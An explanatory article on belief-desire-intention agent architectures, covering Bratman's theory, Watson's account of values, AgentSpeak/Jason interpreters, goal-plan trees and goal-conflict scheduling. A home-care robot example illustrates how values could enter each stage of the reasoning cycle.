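# Values and goal conflicts in belief-desire-intention agents

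## What are beliefs, desires, intentions and values?

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model describes an agent, such as a person, a robot or a program, by what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to do. Its beliefs are the information it holds about the world, itself and other agents, some of which may be false. Its desires are the states of affairs that move it to act, and they may contradict one another. Its intentions are the goals it has committed itself to, together with plans for reaching them. The philosopher Michael Bratman worked out the theory for human beings in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned it into a design for artificial agents. Logicians and programmers later took up the model, and Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating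 Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe BDI as a philosophy of human planning, a logic and a way of writing software.

When engineers apply these words to a robot, they mean data: a list of facts, a list of goals and a stack of plans under way. Hexmoor's lecture slides, *BDI & Reasoning*, connect this usage with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". For example, people can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as a rational player with beliefs and goals, even if they don't know how its program works.

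The belief-desire-intention model does not include values in its name, and most programs based on it leave them out too. A value is a general and lasting standard, such as health or honesty, by which an agent compares outcomes across many situations. To see why the omission matters, suppose a home-care robot looks after an elderly woman who lives alone. It must deliver her medicine at eight in the morning, keep its own battery charged, and respect her wish that nobody wake her. On most mornings she is up by half past seven and these demands do not conflict. One morning, at ten to eight, she is still asleep and the battery is at 18 per cent.

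The robot now faces a goal conflict, where pursuing one goal prevents or hinders another. Driving to the charger would make the medicine late, and delivering it on time would wake her. The robot may also face a moral conflict, where no available option respects all the values or obligations that apply. This depends on facts the robot may not have, such as how much harm an hour's delay would do.

### Why beliefs and desires are not enough

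On the simplest account of rational choice, beliefs and desires would suffice. The robot lists its options and computes for each option *a* an expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) · U(*s*),

where *s* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* if the robot does *a*, and U(*s*) measures how desirable *s* is. Then it does whatever scores highest. Bratman and colleagues allow that this may be a plausible picture of an agent with unlimited computing power. Real agents need time for the sums, and the longer they take, the likelier it is that the world changes and spoils the assumptions behind the sums. Most AI planning programs up to then had a similar blind spot: they searched for a plan as if the world would hold still in the meantime.

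In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for deciding some things in advance. People are "not frictionless deliberators", so they should think when they have time and let the result guide them later. They also need to coordinate with other people and their own later selves. Someone who has decided to fly home on Sunday can arrange the weekend around the flight, and their spouse can plan to meet them at the airport.

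Bratman thinks that defining an intention as only a desire joined to a suitable belief leaves out intentions for the future. The definition fits a man who raises his arm to hail a cab, since he wants a cab and believes that raising his arm will get him one. Bratman's example of an intention for the future is about playing basketball, and it appears in *Practical Reasoning Agents*, the lecture slides for Michael Wooldridge's textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*. A desire to play this afternoon still has to compete with other desires. Once he intends to play, he normally stops weighing the pros and cons, and when the afternoon comes he plays. Bratman is not so much refuting the simpler definition as starting from the role of intentions in planning, and he leaves its defenders to find a desire and a belief that would fill the same role.

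### The work an intention does

An intention first gives an agent the problem of how to carry it out. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. His plan can stay partial for a while, but he must fill in the missing steps before it is too late to take them. He calls this demand means-end coherence.

His plans also rule out some options. He could take an afternoon limousine to the airport, but he is meeting an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine before comparing options. He then compares only the cab and the bus for speed, convenience and cost.

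Such a filter saves effort only if it takes less effort than the deliberation it replaces. Bratman and colleagues suggest quick tests, such as whether two activities overlap in time or place, and accept that a quick filter may let some incompatible options through and block some compatible ones. Leaving plans partial helps avoid conflicts. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for a book, but it need not conflict with a plan to buy the book, since the agent could use a credit card.

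The third role of an intention is to persist. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which has no special authority once the facts turn out differently. Bratman finds the comparison misleading, because reopening a decision takes time and may upset other plans that depend on it. An agent can therefore reasonably carry out an intention that it would reasonably have dropped if it had reconsidered. But it has to reconsider if it comes to believe it cannot do what it intends. When the change is smaller, such as theatre tickets costing more than expected, Bratman leaves the choice of whether to reconsider to habit. He counts the habit as reasonable if in the long run it serves the agent's rational desires well enough.

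In the 1988 design a component called the filter override does the work of these habits. It holds the conditions under which an option gets a hearing even though it clashes with an existing plan. Bratman and colleagues illustrate it with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that sets out to replace the picture tube of a faulty display. In one version Rosie arrives to find that the contrast is off, and a moment's reconsideration saves a tube. In another the old tube turns out to be repairable, and repair is slightly better than replacement, but the comparison takes so long that Rosie would have done better to carry on. No setting of the override gets every case right. If it catches more of the worthwhile changes it will also set off more useless deliberation. (Later programs handle the same problem with explicit rules for giving up intentions.)

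The care robot's behaviour depends heavily on those conditions. If they include a low battery but not a sleeping resident, the robot may interrupt its delivery to charge itself but will never consider interrupting it to let her sleep, even when deliberation would have favoured doing so.

An agent also need not intend every effect it foresees. Someone can intend to go to the dentist, and believe it will hurt, without intending to suffer pain. Similarly, the robot may intend to deliver the medicine, and predict that the noise will wake her, without intending to wake her. Hexmoor adds that agents track whether their intentions succeed but not their side effects. A robot that monitored only its own intentions would record a successful delivery but not the harm of waking her.

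### Deciding what to pursue and how

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, as opposed to what to believe. The textbook account divides it into deliberation and means-ends reasoning. In deliberation, the agent decides which state of affairs to bring about and so forms an intention. In means-ends reasoning, it decides how to bring that state about and so arrives at a plan, which in most BDI programs is a recipe that a programmer wrote beforehand. Not everyone has used "deliberation" this way. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and not about ends, and Bratman and colleagues count any weighing of the options that survive the filter as deliberation, including the choice between a library and a bookshop as ways of getting a book.

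The care robot deliberates when it decides whether to deliver the medicine now or let the woman sleep. If it decides to deliver the medicine, it then reasons about means, such as whether to ring a bell or speak quietly at the bedside. Both decisions affect her, so a value such as her comfort has to influence both kinds of reasoning.

Many writers place goals between desires and intentions. A goal is a desire that the agent has adopted for pursuit. Hexmoor requires an agent's goals to be realistic and consistent with one another, but programming languages are less strict. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan report in *BDI Agent Architectures* (2020) that languages that describe goals as states of the world assume that no single goal contradicts itself, but allow an agent to hold two goals that it cannot achieve together. They also distinguish achievement goals, which the agent drops once it has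 achieved them, from maintenance goals, which it has to keep satisfied. The medicine is an achievement goal, and keeping the battery charged is a maintenance goal. In their own battery example, the agent starts to act on the goal when the charge falls below 20 per cent.

The woman's wish is harder to classify. A programmer could write it as a maintenance goal to keep the bedroom quiet until she gets up. But the wish is hers, not the robot's, so it looks more like a norm, a rule from outside the agent's own desires that obliges, forbids or permits something. It might equally express a preference, a ranking of one option above another, in this case sleep above punctual medicine. Or it may reflect a value, such as respect for her autonomy, which would also apply to her meals and visitors. On this last reading, waking her demotes autonomy (makes the outcome worse by that standard) and, if the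 dose is urgent, promotes health.

### Why a strong desire is not a value

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975), a paper on free will, argues that a value is not just a very strong desire. What a person "most wants" can mean either the object of his strongest desire or what he values most. Watson gives the example of a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. According to Watson, the player does not value the injury at all, so the urge does not give the act even a small positive score for other considerations to outweigh.

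He contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One sees some good in sex but more in celibacy, so he gives up something he values. The other believes his sexual inclinations are the devil's work and sees no loss at all in frustrating them. Both feel sexual desire and may behave alike. In other cases, a person does value what he desires, but desires it more strongly than it deserves.

For Watson, whether a want is a value depends on its source and its role among the person's ends rather than its content. Someone may want to eat because he is hungry, because he wishes to be well nourished or because he enjoys food. A BDI program, which stores a list of the agent's desires, would have the same entry in all three cases. Moral language does not show whether a want is a value either. A man brought up to think divorce wicked may feel guilty at the thought of it long after he has stopped seeing any justification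 for staying married, and his guilt then reflects his upbringing rather than his values.

Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that he would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. These values make up what Watson calls the valuational system, which combines with factual beliefs to yield judgments about what to do, all things considered. The motivational system is whatever actually moves the person to act. The two systems overlap heavily, because a person who was never inclined to act on a supposed value would not really hold it. But a person can still be moved to act against his own judgment.

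In a rival account, Harry Frankfurt had proposed that a person identifies with a desire by wanting it to be the one that moves him to act. Watson replied that such higher-order wants are themselves desires, so they only add to the number of competing desires. Similarly, a programmer who adds desires about desires to the robot's list still has to specify which entries have authority over the others.

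Watson's definition has soft spots, and he admits several. Few people have an articulate conception of the good life, a strong desire can colour a person's judgment for as long as it lasts, and the difference between wanting and valuing is hard to state in terms of behaviour. Applied to machines it raises a further difficulty, since a care robot of the ordinary kind has no cool moment to consult. The reflection has to come from its designers, from clinicians and from the woman herself. (Psychologists, Shalom Schwartz among them, have ways of measuring how people rank their values.)

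Even so, the distinction helps prevent an easy mistake in code, which is to confuse a goal's strength with its importance. Suppose the program raises the urgency of charging as the battery runs down. At 5 per cent, charging is the strongest goal, but electricity has not become more important than the woman's health. It may still be right to charge first, as a means to the robot's other goals, because a robot with a flat battery can't deliver anything.

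### Where the values went

Bratman's description of practical reasoning mentions values. In the sentence quoted in *Practical Reasoning Agents*, an agent weighs considerations that come from what it believes and what it "desires/values/cares about". De Silva and colleagues repeat this list but, one paragraph later, define the architecture by beliefs, goals and intentions. They also leave obligations out of their survey because, they say, these fall outside Bratman's original concept. Agiollo and Omicini group "goals, preferences, and values" under desires.

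The 1988 design by Bratman and colleagues already had this narrowing. It has stores for beliefs, desires, intentions and recipes, and a process that weighs the options that survive the filter. Values would probably have the most influence on this weighing, but Bratman and colleagues set aside the question of how to do it as one common to many architectures.

There is a case for treating values as a kind of desire. The slashes in Bratman's phrase suggest that he regarded desiring, valuing and caring as close relatives, and in his 1992 essay he assumes that practical rationality is fundamentally about satisfying rational desires. Even Watson grants that valuing something is partly wanting it. A designer can list "respect her wishes" among the robot's desires without breaking any rule of the model. But nobody who reads the list afterwards can tell whether an entry is a standard for judging the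 others or one more thing to get done. At ten to eight the robot believes that the woman is asleep, desires to deliver the medicine, to charge and to let her sleep, and intends to deliver at eight, but none of these attitudes ranks her health against her autonomy.

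## How does a BDI program decide what to do?

Even without a ranking of values, the care robot has to do something at ten to eight. What it does depends on the interpreter, the software that runs a BDI program. While the robot is on, the interpreter repeats a short cycle in which it takes in new information, updates the robot's beliefs, picks plans and carries out a step. If the robot charges itself before delivering the medicine, something in that cycle made it do so.

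### From the Procedural Reasoning System to Jason

Georgeff and Lansky write in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987) that most planning systems of the time worked out an entire course of action before starting on it. Their Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) could start acting on a partial plan and change its goals and intentions as the situation changed. They tested it on Flakey, a robot at the research institute SRI, in a space station scenario with navigation and emergency tasks. PRS also handled malfunctions on the space shuttle, as Georgeff and Ingrand report in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*.

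In 1996 Anand Rao published AgentSpeak(L), a small logic-based language. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) describes it as reducing PRS to its bare essentials. For instance, Rao left out maintenance goals and the special plans that let a PRS programmer change how the agent deliberates.

AgentSpeak(L) was at first only defined on paper. Jason, a widely used interpreter written in Java, runs an extended version of it. According to *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025), one of the additions lets agents update their beliefs from what they perceive, which AgentSpeak itself has no way to do.

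### What a plan looks like

An AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, a context condition and a body. The trigger is the event that makes the plan relevant, such as a new goal or a change in the agent's beliefs. The context condition says what the agent must believe for the plan to be applicable. The body lists the steps, which may be actions, subgoals or changes to the agent's beliefs. In the notation, a plus sign marks something new and an exclamation mark a goal to achieve, so `+!deliver(medicine)` is the event of acquiring the goal to deliver the medicine. Two plans for that goal might read:

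```
+!deliver(medicine) : in(resident, bedroom)
    <- !fetch(medicine); ring(bell); hand_over(medicine).

+!deliver(medicine) : in(resident, bedroom) & asleep(resident)
    <- !fetch(medicine); speak(softly); hand_over(medicine).
```

The programmer meant the second plan for mornings when the woman is asleep. But the first plan applies whenever she is in the bedroom, asleep or not, so on those mornings both are applicable. An interpreter that takes the first applicable plan in the file will ring the bell.

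Adding `not asleep(resident)` to the first context condition mostly fixes the problem. But in many BDI languages, as de Silva and colleagues explain, `not` means only that the agent has no such belief and cannot derive one. A robot that has not yet checked the bedroom has no belief that the resident is asleep, so it would treat her as awake and ring the bell. Jason also has strong negation, which lets the programmer require an explicit belief that she is not asleep.

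Programmers usually write these plans by hand, which Léveillé calls tedious and highly error-prone. Léveillé instead offers a tool that generates plans from goals stated in a logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about. The tool works through the combinations of facts the agents may be unsure of, and Léveillé demonstrates it on a small game in which two agents look for treasure. Somebody would still have to state the care robot's goals.

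### Three turns of the cycle

De Silva and colleagues reduce the interpreter to a loop of four steps:

1. Update events. The interpreter adds new events to a queue. External events come from outside, such as a sensor reading or a request, and internal events are subgoals left over from the previous cycle.
2. Update beliefs. It uses the new sensor readings to revise what the agent believes.
3. Select plans. It looks for plans whose trigger matches an event and whose context condition holds. A plan for an external event starts a new intention, while a plan for a subgoal goes on top of the intention that posted it.
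4. Execute one step. It takes the next step of the topmost plan in one intention. If the step is an action, the agent performs it, and if it is a subgoal, it goes into the queue.

An intention in a BDI program is a stack of plans, with the original plan at the bottom and the plan for the current subgoal on top.

To run the cycle by hand, we assume that the robot handles one event per cycle in order of arrival, takes the first applicable plan in the file, and advances whichever intention has waited longest. Each drive counts as a single action. Besides the two delivery plans, the program has one plan to fetch the pills from a dispenser, another to fetch them from a spare box in the kitchen, and a third to drive to the charger and dock when the battery runs low.

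The robot is in the hall when it receives a request to deliver the medicine and, a moment later, a report that its battery is low. In the first cycle, it takes up the request and picks the bell plan. The plan's first step is the subgoal of fetching the pills, which joins the queue behind the battery report. In the second cycle, the robot takes up the battery report and forms an intention to charge. The delivery still has no plan for fetching the pills, so the robot drives to the charger. In the third cycle, it finds a plan for fetching them and drives to the dispenser, because the delivery has now waited longest.

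| After cycle | Belief base | Event queue | Intention stacks, next step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resident in bedroom; resident asleep; battery low; robot in hall | Battery low; fetch medicine | Delivery: (waiting for a plan to fetch), ring bell, hand over |
| 2 | Unchanged | Fetch medicine | Delivery: (waiting for a plan to fetch), ring bell, hand over. Charging: dock |
| 3 | Resident in bedroom; resident asleep; battery low; robot at charger | Change of location | Delivery: pick up medicine, then ring bell, hand over. Charging: dock |

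(The beliefs about the robot's position lag behind its movements, because it perceives the result of an action only at the start of the next cycle. No plan responds to the change of location, so that event will lapse.)

The robot has driven to the charger and away again without charging. It went there because the subgoal of fetching the pills was one place behind the battery report in the queue. If the interpreter had moved the delivery to the back of the queue once it could resume, the robot would have docked first and left for the dispenser one cycle later. Neither order depends on how urgent the dose is. De Silva and colleagues point out that, with such simple scheduling, an action in one intention can destroy the conditions another intention needs. More elaborate schedulers try to avoid this interference.

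### The goal-plan tree

A goal-plan tree shows all the ways the robot could deliver the medicine. The root is the goal of delivering it, which branches into the bell plan and the soft-voice plan. Only one of these has to succeed. Each plan branches into its subgoals, and the robot has to achieve all of them. Both delivery plans contain the subgoal of fetching the pills, which branches into the dispenser plan and the kitchen plan.

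If every plan is applicable, the number of ways to achieve a goal *g* is

N(*g*) = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> Π<sub>*s*</sub> N(*s*),

where *p* runs over the plans for *g* and *s* over the subgoals of each plan, and a plan without subgoals counts as one way. Fetching the pills can happen in two ways, so each delivery plan can too, and the whole tree contains 2 + 2 = 4 ways to deliver the medicine. The number grows quickly. A goal with three plans, each with two subgoals that can happen in four ways, already has 3 × 4 × 4 = 48.

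The interpreter makes one choice at a time instead of comparing these routes in full. It first chooses between the bell and the soft voice, and it chooses between the dispenser and the kitchen only when it reaches that subgoal. This lets the robot use its latest beliefs, for example about whether the dispenser is empty. But because the interpreter doesn't look ahead, it picks a delivery plan without estimating where the rest of the route will lead. If the way to the kitchen passes a barking dog, the soft-voice plan may be the noisier one.

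The charging plan doesn't appear in this tree or any other because a belief triggers it, not a goal. Bordini and colleagues criticise this common way of programming. The designer wants the robot to keep its charge above some threshold, but the program doesn't represent that goal. When the battery is low, the program holds an intention to drive to the charger and dock, with no goal attached to it.

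### When a plan fails

A plan fails when one of its actions fails or when a subgoal has no applicable plan. In some languages, the programmer has to specify what happens next. Jason, for example, suspends the intention and posts a goal-failure event, which can trigger a special plan that typically cleans up and may post the goal again. Other languages recover automatically, and de Silva and colleagues describe the usual method as climbing the goal-plan tree. The interpreter first tries another applicable plan for the same goal. If none is left, it returns to the parent goal and tries the alternatives there, continuing up to the root if necessary.

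Suppose the dispenser is jammed. With automatic recovery, the robot goes to the spare box in the kitchen, which is sensible. If that box is empty too, the robot returns to the goal of delivering the medicine and switches from the bell plan to the soft-voice plan. Switching can't help because both plans need the same pills, and after another round of failures the whole delivery fails.

Recovery can also make matters worse. Suppose the programmer has put the soft-voice plan first to spare the woman the bell, but she sleeps through the soft voice and the robot cannot hand over the pills. The interpreter then automatically tries the remaining plan, so the robot fetches the medicine again and rings the bell, without checking whether she would rather be left asleep.

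The robot would also be holding a second dose by then. Jason and several other languages treat an achievement goal as something to do, such as fetching the pills, and a change in the agent's beliefs will not normally make it drop such a goal. Other languages, including GOAL and 2APL, treat it as a state to reach, such as having the pills in hand, and an agent drops the goal once it believes that the state holds. In Jason, the programmer has to write that test into the program. Going back up the tree also does not undo anything that has happened in the bedroom, so if the first attempt had woken her, she would still be awake when the second began.

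The charging plan fails in a different way. In the fourth cycle it is the charging intention's turn, the robot tries to dock, and it can't because it is standing at the dispenser. There is no second charging plan. There may not be a second reminder either, since in the algorithm that Bordini and colleagues give, a sensor reading produces an event only if the agent does not already have the corresponding belief. The robot already believes that its battery is low, so it could go on believing this, without reacting, until it stops in the corridor. (A program that stored the exact percentage would get a fresh event with every drop.)

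Bordini and colleagues propose that every plan should have an explicit goal, and that reactions to events should be part of the plan whose goal they serve. The robot's charging rule would then be part of a plan whose goal is to keep the battery above its threshold. Their version also lets a programmer state when a goal counts as achieved, and the interpreter checks this at the start of every cycle. They extended Jason and ASTRA, another AgentSpeak platform, in this way and tested them on a tendering task. In the Jason test, one agent invited bids from eleven others. The extended version was faster than ordinary Jason, though they warn that the gain could be specific to this application. For a programmer concerned with values, the explicit goal is probably more useful than the speed, because values can be applied to it.

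### Where the program chooses

At four points in the cycle, a different choice would change what the robot does: which goal to adopt, which plan to use for it, which intention to advance, and whether to allow the resulting action. AgentSpeak chooses plans and intentions with selection functions that a programmer can replace. A further function picks the next event, but this settles only the order in which the robot takes up new goals and other events. De Silva and colleagues report that most BDI languages give an agent no support for deliberating about whether to adopt a goal. The basic cycle also leaves little room to decide whether to allow an action, because it executes the action as soon as it has selected it.

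If the programmer doesn't intervene, a BDI program relies on crude defaults. Many languages choose between applicable plans arbitrarily or by their order in the file, and changing this can mean rewriting part of the interpreter. Jason and the commercial platform JACK advance intentions in order of arrival or by turns. So if the programmer cares more about the woman's sleep than about a quick delivery, the order of two plans in the file may be the only record of that priority. A colleague who later alphabetizes the plans could reverse the priority without knowing it existed.

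Some systems make priorities explicit. JAM, a descendant of PRS, advances the intention with the highest utility, which it computes from the goals the intention serves and the plans it uses. AgentSpeak(RT) lets the programmer give each goal a priority and a deadline, and when the agent can't meet all the deadlines, it pursues the set of achievable goals with the highest priority. In JACK, choosing between applicable plans can itself become a goal, which a special plan handles, for instance by comparing how often each candidate has succeeded before. But a plan's success rate doesn't indicate whether the woman would approve of it, and a priority number can represent urgency instead of importance.

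### What a value could change at each point

When the robot is considering whether to adopt a goal, a value could stop it from accepting the delivery as it stands. If the dose can wait, respect for the woman's autonomy might lead it to adopt the goal of delivering the medicine once she is up. If the robot doesn't know whether the dose can wait, concern for her health might give it a new goal, such as asking the nurse. The robot has more freedom here than later in the cycle, because from then on it is looking for ways to achieve a goal it has already accepted.

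When the robot chooses a plan, it could use her comfort as a reason to prefer the soft voice over the bell, whatever their order in the file. Many proposals for value-based agents apply values at this step. However, the robot can only choose among plans that somebody has written, so if both delivery plans wake her, the best it can do is wake her gently. It would also need to know how much each step promotes or demotes her comfort, which an ordinary AgentSpeak plan does not specify. Because a plan may have subgoals that the robot has not yet worked out, the plan's score would have to be an estimate over a whole branch of the tree.

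The choice of which intention to advance determines what the robot does first. A robot that gave weight to her health might have fetched the pills before charging, if 18 per cent was enough for the trip. On most days the order makes little difference because the robot will do both. It matters when there is a deadline, or when pursuing one intention interferes with the other, as happened at the charger. The robot may need to apply the same value here as well as when choosing plans, since a robot that always picks the gentlest delivery plan could still delay the delivery until nine.

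A value could work as a veto just before an action, for example by forbidding the bell while she is asleep. The check is simple to add, because every action passes through this point whatever plan it came from. But it tests each action separately, without access to the reasons for it. If the interpreter treats a forbidden action as a failed one, recovery starts and the robot looks for another plan, which could be using the soft voice or switching on the bedroom light. A veto also cannot make the robot do something it has left undone, such as bringing a dose that it has put off for too long.

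## How does an agent detect that its goals conflict?

The care robot drove to its charger and away again because the interpreter never checked whether one intention would interfere with the other. Most agent platforms lack this check. In *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, Winikoff calls them "surprisingly naive" about how goals interact. To avoid this problem, an agent has to detect a conflict before it acts, and what it should look for depends on how the goals conflict.

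### Incompatible states, scarce resources and spoiled steps

Some goals conflict because they cannot both come true. Suppose the robot has one goal that the woman swallows her pill at eight and another that she sleeps until nine. She can't swallow a pill while asleep, so no plan can achieve both.

To detect a conflict between goals, the program needs a description of the state each goal is meant to bring about. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues) distinguishes this declarative side of a goal from its procedural side, the set of plans for achieving it. A program that stores only the label `deliver(medicine)` and some plans has no states to compare. The program also needs the times when each state must hold, and facts such as that swallowing requires being awake. *Representation and Reasoning for Goals in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah,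 Padgham and Harland) notes that an agent's goals in Rao and Georgeff's BDI logic are by definition a consistent set of desires. Goals therefore cannot conflict in that logic, but most programs do not guarantee such consistency.

Other goals are compatible but compete for a resource. Suppose delivering the medicine uses 10 per cent of the battery and bringing in the post uses 12. With 18 per cent left, the robot can do either task but not both, whatever the order, unless it charges in between. A conflict over its only arm is easier to settle, because the arm is free again after the first task.

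In the third kind of conflict, a step in one plan undoes a condition that a step in another plan needs, as when the robot drove off to the dispenser before docking at the charger. Researchers call being at the charger a preparatory effect because one step of an intention brings it about and a later step of the same intention relies on it.

Finishing one plan before starting the next would have prevented this, but it does not always work. Yao and Logan (2016), in *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*, give the example of a Mars rover that has to test a rock and upload an image. To test the rock, it collects a sample and then analyses it, which overwrites the image in its data buffer. To upload the image, it compresses it and then transmits it, which requires turning away from the rock. If the rover finishes the rock test first, it loses the image. If it finishes the upload first,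 it is no longer in position to collect the sample. The other four of the six possible orders work, because in each the rover collects the sample and compresses the image before it analyses or transmits anything.

(BOID, an architecture that adds obligations to the BDI attitudes, has fifteen types of conflict, according to which attitudes clash.)

### Working out the effects of a goal in advance

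An agent usually adopts a goal before it knows which plans it will use, so it can't determine the goal's effects directly. *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) addresses this by summarizing the goal-plan tree. At compile time, an algorithm works out which of each goal's effects are necessary, meaning that they occur however the agent achieves the goal, and which are only possible. It does the same for preconditions.

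The algorithm works from the bottom of the tree upwards. A plan has the effects of its own actions and those of all its subgoals. An effect is necessary for a goal only if every plan for the goal has it, and possible if at least one plan might. In simplified form, for a plan *p* with subgoals *s*,

Nec(*p*) = E(*p*) ∪ ⋃<sub>*s*</sub> Nec(*s*) and Pos(*p*) = E(*p*) ∪ ⋃<sub>*s*</sub> Pos(*s*),

where E(*p*) is the set of effects of the plan's own actions. For a goal *g* with plans *p*,

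Nec(*g*) = ⋂<sub>*p*</sub> Nec(*p*) and Pos(*g*) = ⋃<sub>*p*</sub> Pos(*p*).

The care robot's delivery tree is small enough to work through by hand. Assume that the robot starts at the charger, that both the bell and the soft voice wake the woman, and that the dog barks whenever the robot goes to the kitchen.

| Part of the tree | Necessary effects | Further possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| Dispenser plan | Robot leaves charger | None |
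| Kitchen plan | Robot leaves charger; noise | None |
| Goal: fetch the pills | Robot leaves charger | Noise |
| Bell plan | Robot leaves charger; noise; woman awake | None |
| Soft-voice plan | Robot leaves charger; woman awake | Noise |
| Goal: deliver the medicine | Robot leaves charger; woman awake | Noise |

Before it pursues the delivery, the robot compares the bottom row with the conditions that its current intentions depend on. These are the preparatory effects it has not yet used and any in-conditions, which must hold while a goal or plan is under way. If the robot is only waiting for a parcel, which needs none of these conditions, the delivery is safe. If it is charging, the delivery is unsafe, because every way of delivering the medicine takes it off the charger. If it is calibrating its microphone, which requires quiet, the delivery is possibly unsafe, because it might make noise.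 The robot keeps the summaries up to date, so once it has chosen the soft voice and the dispenser, noise is no longer a possible effect and the delivery becomes safe.

When a new goal would cause a conflict, the agent puts it off until the threatened condition no longer needs protection. This is sensible for charging, which will end. But suppose the robot is already pursuing a goal with the in-condition that the woman stays asleep. The delivery is then unsafe, and the robot will hold back the medicine until she gets up, however urgent the dose. If it had started the delivery first, the rule would have protected the delivery instead. The outcome depends on the order of the goals, not on whether her sleep or her health matters more.

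Deferring whole goals also can't help the Mars rover. Yao and Logan point out that a scheduler based on summary information switches between intentions only when a plan posts a subgoal. The rover's two plans have no subgoals, so the scheduler would have to finish one plan before starting the other, and either order fails.

### Searching for an order that works

Yao and Logan's scheduler, SA, interleaves individual actions. It uses Monte-Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a move is by playing out many random continuations. In SA, a move is either an action in one of the agent's intentions or the choice of a plan for a subgoal.

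The scheduler starts from the current situation and repeats four operations:

1. It follows the most promising branch of its search tree to the end, using a formula that also gives some weight to branches it has rarely tried.
2. It adds a new branch for every step that the agent could take next.
3. It picks one of the new branches at random and simulates random continuations until the agent has achieved all its goals or has no step left to take.
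4. It records the best result and passes it back up the tree.

After a fixed number of rounds, the agent takes the first step of the best branch. For instance, once the rover has collected its sample, it achieves only one goal if it analyses the sample straight away, but both if it compresses the image first, so the search favours compressing the image.

The scheduler compares results in lexicographic order, using each criterion only to break ties on the ones before it. It first prefers schedules that achieve more goals, then fairer ones, in which the times taken to achieve the goals vary less. If the environment changes often, it adds a criterion between these two that favours intentions more likely to become impossible if the agent waits.

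To test SA, Yao and Logan generated 50 sets of ten goal-plan trees. Each tree was five levels deep, and all ten drew their conditions from the same 20 facts, so they could easily interfere. Each goal was achievable on its own. SA ran 100 rounds of search with ten simulations in each. Yao and Logan compared it with three other schedulers: first in, first out, which finishes each intention before starting the next; round robin, which advances the intentions in turn and is Jason's default; and the scheduler based on summary information. The table gives the average number of goals achieved out of ten when only the agent changed the environment and every subplan relied on a preparatory effect.

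| Test | First in, first out | Round robin | Summary information | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans for every goal | 10 | 2.82 | 9.72 | 10 |
| 75% chance that a goal has only one plan | 7.36 | 2.12 | 8.52 | 10 |
| The same, with five actions per plan instead of three | 6.52 | 1.32 | 8.3 | 10 |

In the version with two plans for every goal, when the environment also changed by itself about twice per cycle, SA achieved 9.08 goals. The better of two schedulers that favour the intentions most at risk achieved 8.56, and round robin achieved one.

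The random trees were built to interfere with each other, and no programmer had tried to prevent it, so these figures don't show that ordinary Jason programs fail at most of their goals. But round robin did no better in a more realistic test with a lift in a ten-storey building, where it served an average of 1.1 requests out of ten. The lift can leave for another floor before a passenger has boarded, much as the care robot left the charger before docking. First in, first out and SA both served all ten requests, though waiting times varied much more under first in, first out (a variance of 123 against 28). Doing one thing at a time may be good enough for a robot with few goals and no urgent ones.

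SA took 35 milliseconds to schedule 150 actions. It can reuse a schedule until something changes, but in a busy house it would have to search again often. A later paper, *Intention progression using quantitative summary information*, therefore proposes running simulations before the agent starts, to estimate how likely its intentions are to conflict. In *Extending BDI Agents with Robust Program Execution, Adaptive Plan Library*, Xu (2020) instead uses a general planner to interleave intentions and look for steps that serve two intentions at once. All these methods depend on a correct description of what each action requires and changes. If the programmer forgets to record that the bell wakes the woman, the schedule will look free of conflict.

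### The conflicts that remain

Reordering removes a conflict if some order of the steps achieves every goal, and replanning removes it if a different plan would. Only the conflicts that are left require a judgment about which goal is more important. The robot at the charger had no need to weigh the woman's health against its battery, because it could have docked and then fetched the pills. When the battery has enough charge for either the medicine or the post, a few minutes at the charger may make both possible. But if the woman is asleep at eight and the dose cannot wait, then either she wakes or she misses it, and the robot needs some way to choose. (It may then face a moral conflict as well.)

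In practice it can be hard to tell which conflicts are left. A random search can miss a workable order, and there may be a plan that nobody has written, such as ringing the nurse to ask whether the dose can wait. Reordering can also have a drawback that the program doesn't represent. Giving the medicine at nine instead of eight counts as a complete success if the goal doesn't specify a time.

When SA can't achieve every goal, it achieves as many as it can. Yao and Logan say in a footnote that they assume all goals are equally important, and that the method would be easy to adapt if they were not. Without that change, a robot with time either to deliver the medicine or to water the plants and bring in the post would not deliver the medicine, because the other option achieves two goals instead of one.

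### Utilities, priorities and deadlines

Two extensions of AgentSpeak let the programmer give some goals more weight than others. In AgentSpeak(XL), goals have utilities and deadlines, and the agent tries to maximize an overall score. It passes its intentions to a scheduler called Design-to-Criteria, which respects hard limits on time and resources and also considers softer interactions between tasks (Wagner and Lesser, *Design-to-Criteria Scheduling*). De Silva and colleagues note that the programmer has to specify these interactions by hand, for example by stating that one plan "facilitates" or "hinders" another. The care robot's programmer would have to state that fetching the pills hinders charging.

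*Agent programming with priorities and deadlines* (Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan, 2011) defines an event's priority in AgentSpeak(RT) as a whole number, zero by default, with larger numbers for more important events. The agent also has an estimate of how long each plan takes, at a confidence level the programmer sets. It goes through its intentions from highest to lowest priority and keeps each one it can fit in without missing the deadline of any it has already kept. It drops the rest, since a goal achieved after its deadline is assumed to be worth nothing. It then carries out the remaining intentions in order of deadline, earliest first.

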